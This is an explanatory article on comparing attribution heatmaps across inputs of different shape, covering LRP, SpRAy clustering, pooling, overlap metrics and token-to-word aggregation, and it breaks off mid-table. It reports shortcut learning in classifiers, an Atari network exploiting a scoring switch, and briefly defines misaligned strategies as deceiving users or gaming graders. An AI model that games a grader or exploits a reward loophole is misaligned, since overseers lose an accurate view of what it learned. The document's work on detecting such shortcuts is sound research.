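# Making explanations comparable across inputs of different shape and content

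## What has to match before explanations can be compared

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) studies why machine-learning models produce their outputs. Most XAI methods explain one decision at a time. If a neural network labels a photograph "horse", for example, the explanation describes what drove that output on that input. The most common explanations consist of attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats attribution as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into such contributions. The scores form a heatmap with one value per pixel for an image, and a list with one score per token (a word or a piece of a word) for a text.

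*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) calls this local XAI and distinguishes it from global XAI, which aims to understand the model as a whole. A practical task lies between the two: collecting the explanations of thousands of decisions and finding the strategies in them. A strategy is a way of reaching an output that a model uses on many inputs. Researchers mostly want to find the bad ones. A shortcut is a strategy that relies on a cue which predicts the label in the data but is irrelevant to the task. It is also called a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to count but took its answers from the questioner's reactions (Samek and Müller, 2019, *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*). A misaligned strategy serves an aim the developers did not intend, such as deceiving a user or gaming a grader. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing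 what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar but harmless strategy: a network playing Atari Pinball ignored the flippers and nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely.

### Reading explanations one by one

A single heatmap can expose a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, and found that for some horse pictures the heatmap centred on a source tag in the lower left corner. Cutting out the tag sharply lowered the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". Samek and Müller note that the competition's organisers and participants had missed the tags for years. Only about one horse picture in five had a tag, so a reader who opened a few horse heatmaps could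 easily have seen only horses and riders. One heatmap also doesn't show how often the model uses the same shortcut on other pictures.

A second shortcut in the same study was harder to see. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers' software had added at the image borders to make the pictures square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut, and found it only after grouping the heatmaps automatically with a method they named SpRAy.

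Readers also do poorly in controlled tests. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to depend on an artificial cue and asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who saw explanations but did not know which cue to look for gave the defective models a median of 3, against 4 from participants who saw only the predictions, so the explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the models. Among participants told about possible cues, only those using one concept-based method rejected a defective model. On inputs without the cue, the explanations gave no conclusive sign that a model relied on it, so collecting more heatmaps does not help if none of the inputs contain the cue.

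*Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (2026) recommends aggregating attribution maps over many predictions, because this can reveal a systematic reliance on snow, shadows or image borders that no single example shows. Averaging the maps works when a cue stays in the same place across images, but it fails for ships. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the wheelhouse mattered in one picture and the sails or the bow in another, while the average heatmap only highlighted the centre of the image. Recovering these separate strategies requires comparing individual explanations with each other.

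### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Much of the work on comparing heatmaps uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP starts from the output f(x), for instance the network's score for "horse", and works backwards through the layers until it reaches the pixels. At each step it divides the relevance of a neuron among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

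Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the already computed relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. In the simplest case, zᵢⱼ is the activation of i times the weight of the connection. The sum over h runs over all neurons that feed into j.

Take a toy network with three pixels, two hidden neurons A and B, and an output of 6. Neuron A contributed 4 to the output and B contributed 2, so these are their relevances. A received 3 from pixel 1 and 1 from pixel 2, and its relevance of 4 goes back to them as 3 and 1. B received 3 from pixel 2 and −1 from pixel 3, a total of 2, and its relevance of 2 goes back as 3 and −1. The heatmap is therefore (3, 4, −1). Positive scores are evidence for the label and negative scores evidence against it. The scores add up to 6, the output, and this holds in general: the fractions for each neuron sum to 1, so every layer carries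 the same total and

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x),

where p runs over the pixels.

This property does not guarantee a unique or meaningful decomposition, as Bach and colleagues stress. For example, giving each of the three pixels a score of 2 would also add up to 6. Some versions of LRP also satisfy the property only approximately. A common variant adds a small term ε to the denominator to suppress noise, and Anders and colleagues point out that this term absorbs some of the relevance.

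Different methods, and even different settings of one method, can also explain the same decision differently. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients, which measures contributions relative to a reference input, returns (½, ½) if the reference is (0, 0) and (0, 1) if it is (1, 0). Both answers are correct for the reference used. Anyone comparing explanations across inputs should therefore fix the method and its settings first. Otherwise some of the differences will come from the method or its settings.

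### Shape, position and content

With the method fixed, the explanations still do not line up. Suppose one image is 2 pixels high and 3 wide, another is 3 high and 2 wide, and in both the model relied only on the top right pixel:

| Heatmap | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×3 | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | |
| 3×2 | 0, 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Subtracting one grid from the other is undefined. Both hold six numbers, so one could write them out row by row, as (0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0). These lists can be subtracted, but the result is wrong because the third number is for the top right cell in one list and the middle left cell in the other.

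Texts have the same problem. In a 10-token film review the decisive word "dreadful" is the 2nd token, and in a 45-token review it is the 40th. Suppose it scores 5 in both and every other token scores 0. If we pad the shorter list of scores with zeros and compare the lists position by position, the two explanations have nothing in common, even though the model made both decisions for the same reason. The first explanation perfectly matches that of a third 10-token review, where the model relied on a different word, "Swedish", which is also the 2nd token and has the only nonzero score, 5.

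These examples mix three kinds of mismatch, which need different remedies. Explanations differ in shape when they have different numbers or arrangements of entries. Resizing or padding fixes this. They differ in position when the same evidence appears in different entries. Resizing doesn't fix that, because a tag in the left corner of a photograph stays on the left. Canonicalization is meant to remove both mismatches by bringing explanations to one standard shape, position and scale before they are compared.

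Even then, the content may not match. A model may rely on "dreadful" in one review and "awful" in another, different tokens with the same role. Heatmaps can also highlight the same region when the evidence differs, as *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows. A model estimated the ages of three people, and all three heatmaps highlighted the eyes without showing what the model had used there. It had used large irises and round eyes for the child, the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles for the oldest person.

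### The map into a shared space

Let E(x) be the explanation of the model's output on input x. Its shape depends on x. It is an h×w grid for an image of that size, a list of L scores for a text of L tokens, or a graph if the explanation is a circuit (a small part of the model's computation graph that carries out a given behaviour). A map φ takes each E(x) to a vector φ(E(x)) of d numbers. Both d and the meaning of each coordinate are the same for every input, so ℝᵈ is a shared coordinate space.

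A useful φ should place the vectors φ(E(x)) and φ(E(x′)) close together if the model used the same strategy on x and x′, and far apart if it used different strategies. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone. A φ that maps every explanation to zero puts them all together, whatever the strategy. A φ that keeps every score in its original position separates almost any two explanations, including those for the two "dreadful" reviews.

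The same conflict arose long ago in computer vision. Programs that match the same spot in two photographs describe each image patch with a vector, which ideally stays the same when the light or angle changes. Pautrat, Larsson and colleagues (2020) write in *Online Invariance Selection for Local Feature Descriptors* that "more invariance means less informative descriptors". Their method therefore learns several descriptors with different degrees of invariance and chooses among them according to the context.

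*Möbius Invariants of Shapes and Images* (2016) expresses the two demands with two constants. Carried over to explanations, with D(x, x′) for the true difference in strategy, the idea is

c₁ · D(x, x′) ≤ ‖φ(E(x)) − φ(E(x′))‖ ≤ c₂ · D(x, x′).

A small c₂ means fewer false alarms, in which equal things look different, and a large c₁ means fewer misses, in which different things look equal. For geometric shapes, D is defined as the distance that remains after discounting a known group of transformations, such as rotations, and the conflict largely goes away. *Low Dimensional Invariant Embeddings for Universal Geometric Learning* (2022) constructs maps for point clouds that ignore a chosen group of transformations and still send different clouds to different points, although these maps may distort the distances between clouds.

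Strategies have no such group. Position is irrelevant to the reviewer's "dreadful", but it is the best clue to the aeroplane padding, which always lies at the border. A φ that discards position therefore makes the "dreadful" strategy easier to find but hides the padding one, and the analyst has to choose φ before knowing which shortcuts the model has. The information φ discards is the resolution loss, and no later step of the analysis can recover it from the vectors.

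### Pooling, distances and clusters

Most maps in use combine a few standard operations. Pooling replaces the values at many positions with a single number. Distance or similarity measures compare the resulting vectors or sets, and a clustering method such as k-means groups them.

| Operation | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum pooling | Add the values | (3, 4, −1) gives 6 |
| Mean pooling | Add the values and divide by their number | (3, 4, −1) gives 2 |
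| Max pooling | Keep the largest value | (3, 4, −1) gives 4 |
| Euclidean distance | Square root of the summed squared differences | (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 5 apart |
| Cosine distance | 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors | (1, 2) and (10, 20) are 0 apart; (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1 apart |
| Jaccard similarity | Shared members of two sets divided by all their members | {dreadful, plot, dull} and {dreadful, plot, cast} give 2/4 = 0.5 |
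| k-means | Assign each point to the nearest of k centres, move each centre to the mean of its points, repeat until nothing changes | 1, 2, 9, 10 with k = 2 give {1, 2} and {9, 10}, with centres 1.5 and 9.5 |

Pooling can remove mismatches of both shape and position. In *"What is relevant in a text document?"*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) classify newsgroup posts with a network that contains a max-pooling layer, which they note lets the network detect a feature regardless of where it occurs in the text. They also apply sum pooling to the explanation itself. Their network represents each word by a vector, LRP scores every component of that vector, and summing these scores gives one score per word.

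Pooling too much can remove the differences that explanations are meant to show. Sum pooling over a whole LRP heatmap returns the model's output, f(x), because the scores add up to it. A horse recognised by its rider and a horse recognised by a tag therefore get the same result if their outputs are equal. Mean pooling depends on length. If one word scores 5 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.5 in a 10-token review and about 0.11 in a 45-token review. Max pooling gives 5 for both, but it doesn't show which word scored 5, so the review whose classification depended on "Swedish" also gets 5.

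The choice of distance also matters because LRP scores grow with the output. Two decisions made on the same grounds, one with a large output and one with a small output, can be far apart in Euclidean distance but have a cosine distance near zero. Jaccard similarity needs a cut-off to decide which tokens belong to each set, and then ignores the size of their scores. k-means returns k groups even when the data contain more or fewer than k strategies.

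### What was used and what was present

One can also fill the coordinates with activations, which record how strongly parts of the network responded to an input. Unlike an attribution, an activation shows only that something was present, not that the model used it for this output. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the horse tag out of pictures given to two classifiers, one classifier's "horse" score fell markedly and the other's hardly moved. Both had received the same tagged pictures, so a vector that recorded only the tag's presence could not have distinguished them.

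In large networks, the most active parts of a model can differ greatly from those that most affect its output. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) studies Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active entries, or latents, from a large learned dictionary. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The researchers switched off each active latent in turn and measured how much this weakened the answer "Sacramento". Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. The latents for California and the Los Angeles Lakers both ranked in the top five by effect but 97th and 70th by activation.

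Attribution in that study is, roughly, a latent's activation times its estimated effect per unit on the output. A latent with activation 10 and no effect scores 0, while one with activation 2 and an effect of 3 per unit scores 6. On a similar prompt about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California latent had little effect, although the topic was much the same. The study calls the capital example "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts the method found no interesting intermediate steps. The three-against-eight comparison comes from one prompt, so it does not measure how often activation is misleading.

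In a search over many decisions, activation vectors tend to group inputs by what they contain, while attribution vectors tend to group them by how the model used that content. However, attributions are still estimates. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods highlighted a pasted hospital tag even in models that did not rely on it. A cluster of heatmaps centred on a tag is therefore a reason to remove the tag and check whether the output changes.

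## Bringing image heatmaps to one shape

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) exposed the aeroplane padding. Its map φ lays a coarse grid over every heatmap and adds up the scores in each cell, and each total becomes one coordinate of a vector. Two heatmaps are close together if their relevance falls in the same cells. Lapuschkin and colleagues then group the vectors with spectral clustering, which finds groups using a graph of nearest neighbours.

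### SpRAy step by step

The analysis runs on one class at a time. For "horse", LRP first produces a heatmap of the "horse" score for every horse picture.

The second step shrinks every heatmap to a grid of the same size. In the PASCAL VOC experiments the grid had 20×20 cells, so each heatmap became a vector of 400 numbers. Opposite scores within a cell cancel out, so a cell that contained 3 and −3 looks the same as one that contained only zeros. Lapuschkin and colleagues got qualitatively the same results with grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 50×50 cells.

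Next comes the similarity graph, in which each heatmap is a node with links to its k nearest neighbours:

wᵢⱼ = 1 if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i, or i among those of j; otherwise wᵢⱼ = 0.

For n heatmaps, the researchers set k to log(n). If W is the matrix of all wᵢⱼ, and D is a diagonal matrix holding each heatmap's number of links, the graph Laplacian is

L = D − W, with dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ.

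To see why this matrix helps, take any list v with one number per heatmap. Then

vᵀLv = Σ wᵢⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of heatmaps. It is small if linked heatmaps have similar numbers. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are the lists (of length 1 and at right angles to each other) that keep this sum as small as possible. Their values hardly change within a tightly linked group, but they jump from one group to the next.

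Suppose heatmaps 1 and 2 highlight a rider and are linked only to each other, and heatmaps 3 and 4 highlight a tag and are linked only to each other. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0, 2 and 2. Up to scaling, the eigenvectors for the eigenvalue 0 are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each heatmap's coordinates are its entries in these two eigenvectors, so heatmaps 1 and 2 are at (1, 0) and heatmaps 3 and 4 are at (0, 1). A clustering method such as k-means can then separate the two pairs.

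The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. In real data the groups usually have some links between them. If a weak link of 0.1 joins heatmaps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. The large jump after the second eigenvalue remains. Its size, λᵢ₊₁ − λᵢ, is the eigengap, and its position suggests how many clusters to look for.

The eigengap becomes less clear as groups overlap. Lapuschkin and colleagues show this with random samples around the four centres 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the first four eigenvalues are exactly zero. With 0.4, they are not all zero, but the gap after the fourth is still clear. With 0.8, there is no clear gap, although the samples still come from four groups. So a spectrum without a clear gap is weak evidence that a model used only one strategy.

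In their experiments, the researchers used a normalised Laplacian, L_sym = D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2), because it makes eigenvalues comparable between classes with different numbers of pictures. They also plotted the heatmaps as points in a plane with t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar items close together. Finally, an analyst looks at pictures and heatmaps from each cluster and decides whether the strategy is legitimate.

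### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

The study compared a Fisher vector classifier with a deep neural network. The Fisher vector classifier is an older type of model that summarises many small patches of an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two models were almost equally good at ranking horse pictures above other pictures, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

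The eigenvalues of their heatmaps were very different. For the Fisher vector classifier there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. For the neural network the largest gap came after the first, which indicates a single connected group. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used for "horse":

- a horse, usually with its rider
- a source tag in portrait pictures
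- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition
- a source tag in landscape pictures

Clustering the photographs themselves grouped them by the colours and layout of the scene. This did not reveal the tag, because the tag covers only a few pixels.

The hurdles also show why accuracy is a poor substitute for heatmaps. Both classifiers recognised horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles themselves. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees.

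In boat pictures, the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the water, and the boat itself often counted as evidence against "boat" because it hid the water. The classifier labeled a picture of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

The neural network used the padding shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had scaled each picture to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the rest of the square by copying the border pixels. There were several unusually large gaps between the eigenvalues for "aeroplane", and one small cluster contained heatmaps with high scores along the top and bottom borders.

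To check that the padding affected the output, the researchers made the pictures square in five other ways: mirroring the image at its edges, cropping it, or filling the space with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. All five lowered the average "aeroplane" score, noise the most. Sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did. Adding strips of sky blue to pictures without aeroplanes raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. Most of the network's positive relevance for "aeroplane" was still on the aeroplanes, so it did not depend mainly on the padding.

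### Why one tag can form two clusters

The horse tag is a single shortcut, but SpRAy split it into two clusters, one for each picture format. A simplified calculation shows how preprocessing can cause such a split, though it does not reproduce the study's own preprocessing.

Suppose a portrait image is 300 pixels wide and 400 high, and a landscape image is 400 wide and 300 high. In both, a small tag lies 10 pixels from the left edge and 10 from the bottom. We bring both heatmaps to a square and divide each into 10×10 cells, counting columns from the left and rows from the bottom.

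| Preprocessing | Tag in the portrait image | Tag in the landscape image |
|---|---|---|
| Centred padding to 400×400 | 60 from left, 10 from bottom: column 2, row 1 | 10 from left, 60 from bottom: column 1, row 2 |
| Stretching to 400×400 | 13 from left, 10 from bottom: column 1, row 1 | 10 from left, 13 from bottom: column 1, row 1 |
| Centred cropping to 300×300 | cut off | cut off |

Padding adds 50 pixels on the left of the portrait image and 50 at the bottom of the landscape image, which pushes the tags into different cells. If all the relevance is on the tag, the cosine distance between the two padded heatmaps is 1. A heatmap of the tag and a heatmap of the horse's head would also have a distance of 1, because cosine distance doesn't depend on how close the cells are to each other. A 5×5 grid, with cells 80 pixels wide, would put both padded tags in the bottom left cell, but it would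 also merge the tag with anything else in that corner.

The problem also occurs when all images have the same size and layout, as in the 941 frames of the Atari Pinball game to which Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied SpRAy. For about half of the recorded time, the network moved the ball up and down over a scoring switch. The heatmaps changed with the ball's position, so SpRAy split this one behaviour into two clusters, one with the ball high and one with the ball low.

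An analyst can easily merge two large clusters by eye, but a shortcut that occurs in only a few pictures, at many different positions, may not form a cluster.

### Stretching, padding and cropping

Stretching keeps relative positions, so a point near the bottom left corner stays near that corner whatever the picture's format. The researchers equalised the aspect ratios this way before averaging the heatmaps of each class, and the average for the Fisher vector classifier's horses was brightest along the bottom and in the bottom left corner. But stretching distorts shapes. If the tag in the example is 100 pixels wide, it covers a third of the portrait image's width and a quarter of the landscape image's. After stretching, it covers four columns of the grid in the portrait heatmap and three in the landscape one, so the two heatmaps overlap but no longer match exactly.

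Padding keeps shapes and proportions but shifts positions. Zeros added around a finished heatmap can't affect the model's decision, but padding added to the picture is part of the model's input, and the aeroplane network learned to use it. When a model receives padded pictures, the analyst should keep the padded area in the heatmap, since cropping it out would have removed the evidence for the aeroplane shortcut.

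Cropping is the riskiest choice for this kind of search because tags, watermarks and padding tend to be near the borders. In the example, a centred crop removes the tag from both heatmaps, so the vectors don't show that the model relied on it.

Colour can also get lost at this stage. Heatmap software usually adds up the scores of the red, green and blue channels to get one score per pixel. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) kept the three channels separate in an experiment with coloured digits because the shortcut they had planted was a colour.

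### Normalisation and registration

Even on the same grid, two heatmaps can differ just because one output was larger. Dividing each heatmap by its total fixes this in simple cases. For example, (0, 0, 6) and (0, 0, 12) both become (0, 0, 1). It fails when evidence for and against the label nearly cancels out. The heatmap (5, −4.9) has a total of 0.1, so it becomes (50, −49). Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids this and gives about (0.51, −0.49). Both methods remove the strength of the decision from the comparison.

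Registration warps each image so that corresponding parts have the same coordinates. This is standard practice in brain imaging, where software deforms each person's scan to fit a template brain. Applying the same deformation to a heatmap puts it in the template's coordinates, so a given coordinate refers to roughly the same structure in every person. But registration also removes most individual differences in anatomy.

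Ordinary photographs have no such template, because a horse may face the camera, jump sideways or stand half outside the picture. Registration could also make a shortcut harder to find. Lining up the horses' heads would scatter the source tags, because the tags are positioned relative to the corner of the picture, not the horse.

Another option is to discard position. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest preprocessing heatmaps with Fourier transforms, which describe a heatmap by its repeating patterns. The strengths of these patterns stay the same when the whole heatmap shifts, provided that whatever leaves on one side re-enters on the other. The two padded tags would then match, but a tag in any other corner would also match them.

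For moving objects one can also measure the relevance inside a region that follows each object. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for Breakout, an Atari game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. For the ball, the paddle and the tunnel that a good player digs through the wall, they calculated

r = (relevance on the object / total relevance) × (area of the frame / area of the object).

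An object that covers 1% of the frame and receives 20% of the relevance gets r = 20. The formula corrects for object size and for the larger outputs of better-trained networks. The researchers applied it to 200 snapshots from each of six training runs. The ball became relevant first, then the paddle, and then the tunnel after about 40 to 50 rounds of training. Three numbers per frame were enough to follow this change of strategy, but the researchers had to know beforehand which objects mattered.

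### Overlap with a marked region

A much coarser map compares each heatmap with a region that a person has marked as the relevant part of the image. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, reduce each comparison to three numbers. Let G be the set of marked pixels and S the set of pixels with high attribution:

- IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|, the Jaccard similarity of the two sets
- ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|, the share of the marked region that the model used
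- saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the used pixels that lie in the marked region

If a person marks 100 pixels, the heatmap highlights 50, and 25 are in both sets, the three scores are 25/125 = 0.2, 25/100 = 0.25 and 25/50 = 0.5. These scores don't depend on the size or format of the image or the position of the object. Most attribution methods return continuous values, so the user first has to choose a cut-off for S, for example one standard deviation above the mean.

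Combining the scores with whether the model was right gives eight patterns:

| Overlap | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

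Boggust and colleagues gave a dermatologist half an hour with a model that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. Sorting the pictures by pattern revealed correct "benign" predictions that relied on objects beside the lesion. In this dataset, such objects appeared only in benign pictures. The dermatologist could tolerate a few of these cases, but after seeing how many there were, said, "I would discard the model."

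But low overlap is not always a fault. The dermatologist found it interesting that the model sometimes used skin around the lesion, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible border. The marking can also be wrong. In a second case study, on beer reviews, a researcher noticed incomplete or incorrect annotations that an earlier manual analysis had missed.

Shared Interest's main weakness for finding unknown shortcuts is that it can't distinguish between different kinds of evidence outside the marked region. If the region is the horse, a heatmap entirely on the source tag and one entirely on a hurdle both score 0, 0, 0. SpRAy separates these two strategies, while Shared Interest can only flag both groups of pictures for inspection. However, Shared Interest needs no clusters and can flag a single odd picture.

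Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, go one step further and average the overlap over a whole dataset, which gives one number per model:

EA = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is either the IoU for image i or the result of the Pointing Game, which is 1 if the highest-scoring pixel lies in the marked region and 0 otherwise. The test used handwritten digits with a coloured square in the corner. One network was trained on images where the colour revealed the digit, and another on images with random colours. Both were at least 98% accurate on test images where colour and digit matched. The highest-scoring pixel was on the digit in 69.9% of images for the network trained with random colours, but in only 4.8% for the other.

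The results for faces were less clear-cut. The researchers trained a network to recognise smiles on data in which nearly all smiling people had black hair. It was 93.6% accurate on similarly biased test data, but its highest-scoring pixel was never on the mouth. For a network trained on balanced data, that pixel was on the mouth in only 26.3% of images. This was partly because the network also used the cheeks and eyes, so a low percentage doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut.

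Marking several regions keeps more detail. Bang and colleagues trained three more smile classifiers, all 92 to 93% accurate, and compared their heatmaps with separate regions for the hair, eyes, mouth, nose and skin. The highest-scoring pixel was most often on the mouth for the first classifier (84% of images) and on the nose for the second (54%). For the third, it was on the mouth in 39% of images and on the nose in 30%. These five regions form a small shared coordinate space, but it omits any cue that nobody thought to mark.

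The scores also depend heavily on the attribution method. Across ImageNet classifiers, average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which produces smoother heatmaps from a late layer of the network. Bang and colleagues advise against comparing transformers with convolutional networks even when the method is the same, because plain gradients tend to highlight rectangular patches in transformers.

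### From 20 classes to 1,000

PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, few enough for a person to compare the eigenvalues of each, but the ImageNet benchmark has 1,000. Anders and colleagues therefore used a score to rank the classes automatically instead of reading the eigengaps.

They start from the spectral embedding, in which the coordinates of a heatmap are its entries in the leading eigenvectors. They cluster these points several times, with different methods or numbers of clusters, and measure how well each clustering C separates them. The measure comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which looks for directions in which the clusters are far apart but internally compact. In one dimension this amounts to comparing

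S_b = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)² and S_w = Σₖ Σᵢ (xᵢ − μₖ)²,

where μₖ is the mean of cluster k, μ is the mean of all points, and the sum over i covers the points in cluster k. For the clusters {1, 2} and {9, 10}, S_b is 32 and S_w is 1, a ratio of 32. For {1, 2} and {3, 4} the ratio is only 2. The score τ of a class is the average separability R(C) over all m clusterings:

τ = (1/m) Σ R(C).

The digit experiment tested this score on known shortcuts. For each of the ten digits, the researchers coloured 20% of that digit's pictures and trained a separate network. The score was high for six digits but close to zero for the digit 8. The network for 8 often mistook other digits for an 8 when they had the same colour, so SpRAy missed a shortcut that the network had at least partly learned.

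On ImageNet, the researchers checked the ranking by hand, looking for likely shortcuts in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good indicator of a likely shortcut. In the other two groups the ranking was little better than chance, and even the lowest-ranked classes contained some likely shortcuts. The researchers labelled shortcuts using their own judgement of what a model should use, so the check is partly subjective. It supports using τ to decide which classes to inspect first, but not to declare a class free of shortcuts.

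The clusters were often easy to interpret. For "garbage truck", one cluster contained pictures with the same watermark. For "stole", a kind of shawl, the heatmaps in one cluster highlighted mannequins' heads. "Carton" had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters at the centre and one in Latin letters at the bottom right. "Laptop" had a strikingly high score because a large group of almost identical pictures showed the same computer from the same angle with different patterns on its lid.

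A fixed grid best captures cues like these, which all look similar and stay in roughly the same place from picture to picture. Anders and colleagues also clustered attributions from deeper layers of the network, where position matters less.

### Software

Three open-source packages, described in a 2026 software paper by Anders and colleagues, now cover the whole process. Zennit computes the heatmaps, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy displays the results.

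Zennit implements LRP for PyTorch and lets users assign different LRP rules to different layers. Its "canonizers" temporarily rewrite a network into a form the rules can handle, for example by merging a normalisation layer into the layer next to it. Despite their name, they do not align heatmaps with each other.

CoRelAy has a ready-made SpRAy pipeline modelled on the ImageNet study. One published example computes eight eigenvalues, runs k-means with every number of clusters from 2 to 20, and draws the result with t-SNE. Users can replace any step, including the preprocessing and the distance measure. The software stores intermediate results, so users can try another setting without repeating the whole analysis. This makes it practical to compare stretched and padded heatmaps, for example.

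ViRelAy is a web application that shows the clusters as coloured points. Users can select points to see the corresponding pictures, with or without their heatmaps, and can export a selection or share it as a link so that others can examine the same cluster.

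## Turning token attributions of any length into one vector

The bottom left cell of a heatmap covers the same corner of every image, but the seventh token of a text may be a verb in one review and a comma in the next. The remedies for images therefore work badly for texts. Padding does not line up the same word, as the two "dreadful" reviews showed. Cutting every list after 50 scores removes the scores of all later tokens, and a reviewer may well put the rating at the end. Stretching a 10-token list to 40 entries gives each token four entries, so entry 7 belongs to the second token of the short text but to the seventh token of a 40-token text.

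A common solution is to give each word its own coordinate, regardless of its position in the input. Attribution methods score tokens, so this requires first merging the token scores into word scores.

### From tokens to words

Language models split rarer words into pieces, and each piece gets its own score. If "flippantly" consists of "flip", "pant" and "ly" with scores of 4, 1 and 1, the word scores 6 by summing, 2 by averaging and 4 by taking the maximum. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) sums the scores, *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) averages them, and *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum. Summing preserves the total, which is useful when the scores add up to the model's output. Averaging lowers a word's score when some of its pieces matter little.

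The choice between sum and maximum seems to matter little. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained film-review classifiers to use certain actors' names as shortcuts and tried to detect those names from the attributions. Switching between sum and maximum had only a minor effect. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) merged the tokens of each whole example in a prompt and found the same overall trend with sum and maximum.

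Merging becomes harder when two models split the same text differently. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) spreads each token's score evenly over its characters, then adds up the character scores in each word. If one model gives "dreadful" a score of 5 and another gives 3 to "dread" and 2 to "ful", the word scores 5 in both. The paper uses this method to compare 239 language models on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. Each coordinate stands for one word in one question, paired with one answer option. The models share these coordinates because they are all given the same questions, but two different texts would have no coordinates in common.

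Repeated words need a rule too. If "the" occurs 20 times with a score of 0.3 each time, summing gives it 6, more than a single decisive "dreadful" with a score of 5. Keeping only each word's largest score gives 0.3 and 5, but loses how often each word occurred.

The size of the scores can also vary with the length of the text. Scaling every vector to the same norm corrects this, but not a poor ranking of the words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in text classifiers and found that most attribution methods were worse at ranking the planted words first in longer texts.

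### One coordinate per vocabulary item

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) developed the best-documented version of this map in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*. They used BERT, a small language model from 2018 with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, and did not merge word pieces into whole words.

They first score each token with Grad-L2. BERT represents each token by a vector, and the gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each component of that vector. The token's score is the length of this gradient. For example, a gradient of (3, −4) gives a score of 5. The scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a word was evidence for or against the label.

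Each vocabulary item vⱼ then receives one number:

rⱼ = the score sᵢ with the largest |sᵢ| among all tokens i that are equal to vⱼ, or 0 if vⱼ does not occur.

Next, the method keeps only the k largest entries of r and sets the rest to zero. The researchers mostly used k = 5. Finally, the method divides the vector by its length, so every text has a vector of length 1.

Here are two invented reviews with invented scores and k = 3. Tokens not listed score 0.

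| Step | "Dull plot, 3/10" | "We left after 10 minutes. 3/10 from me" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 6 | 11 |
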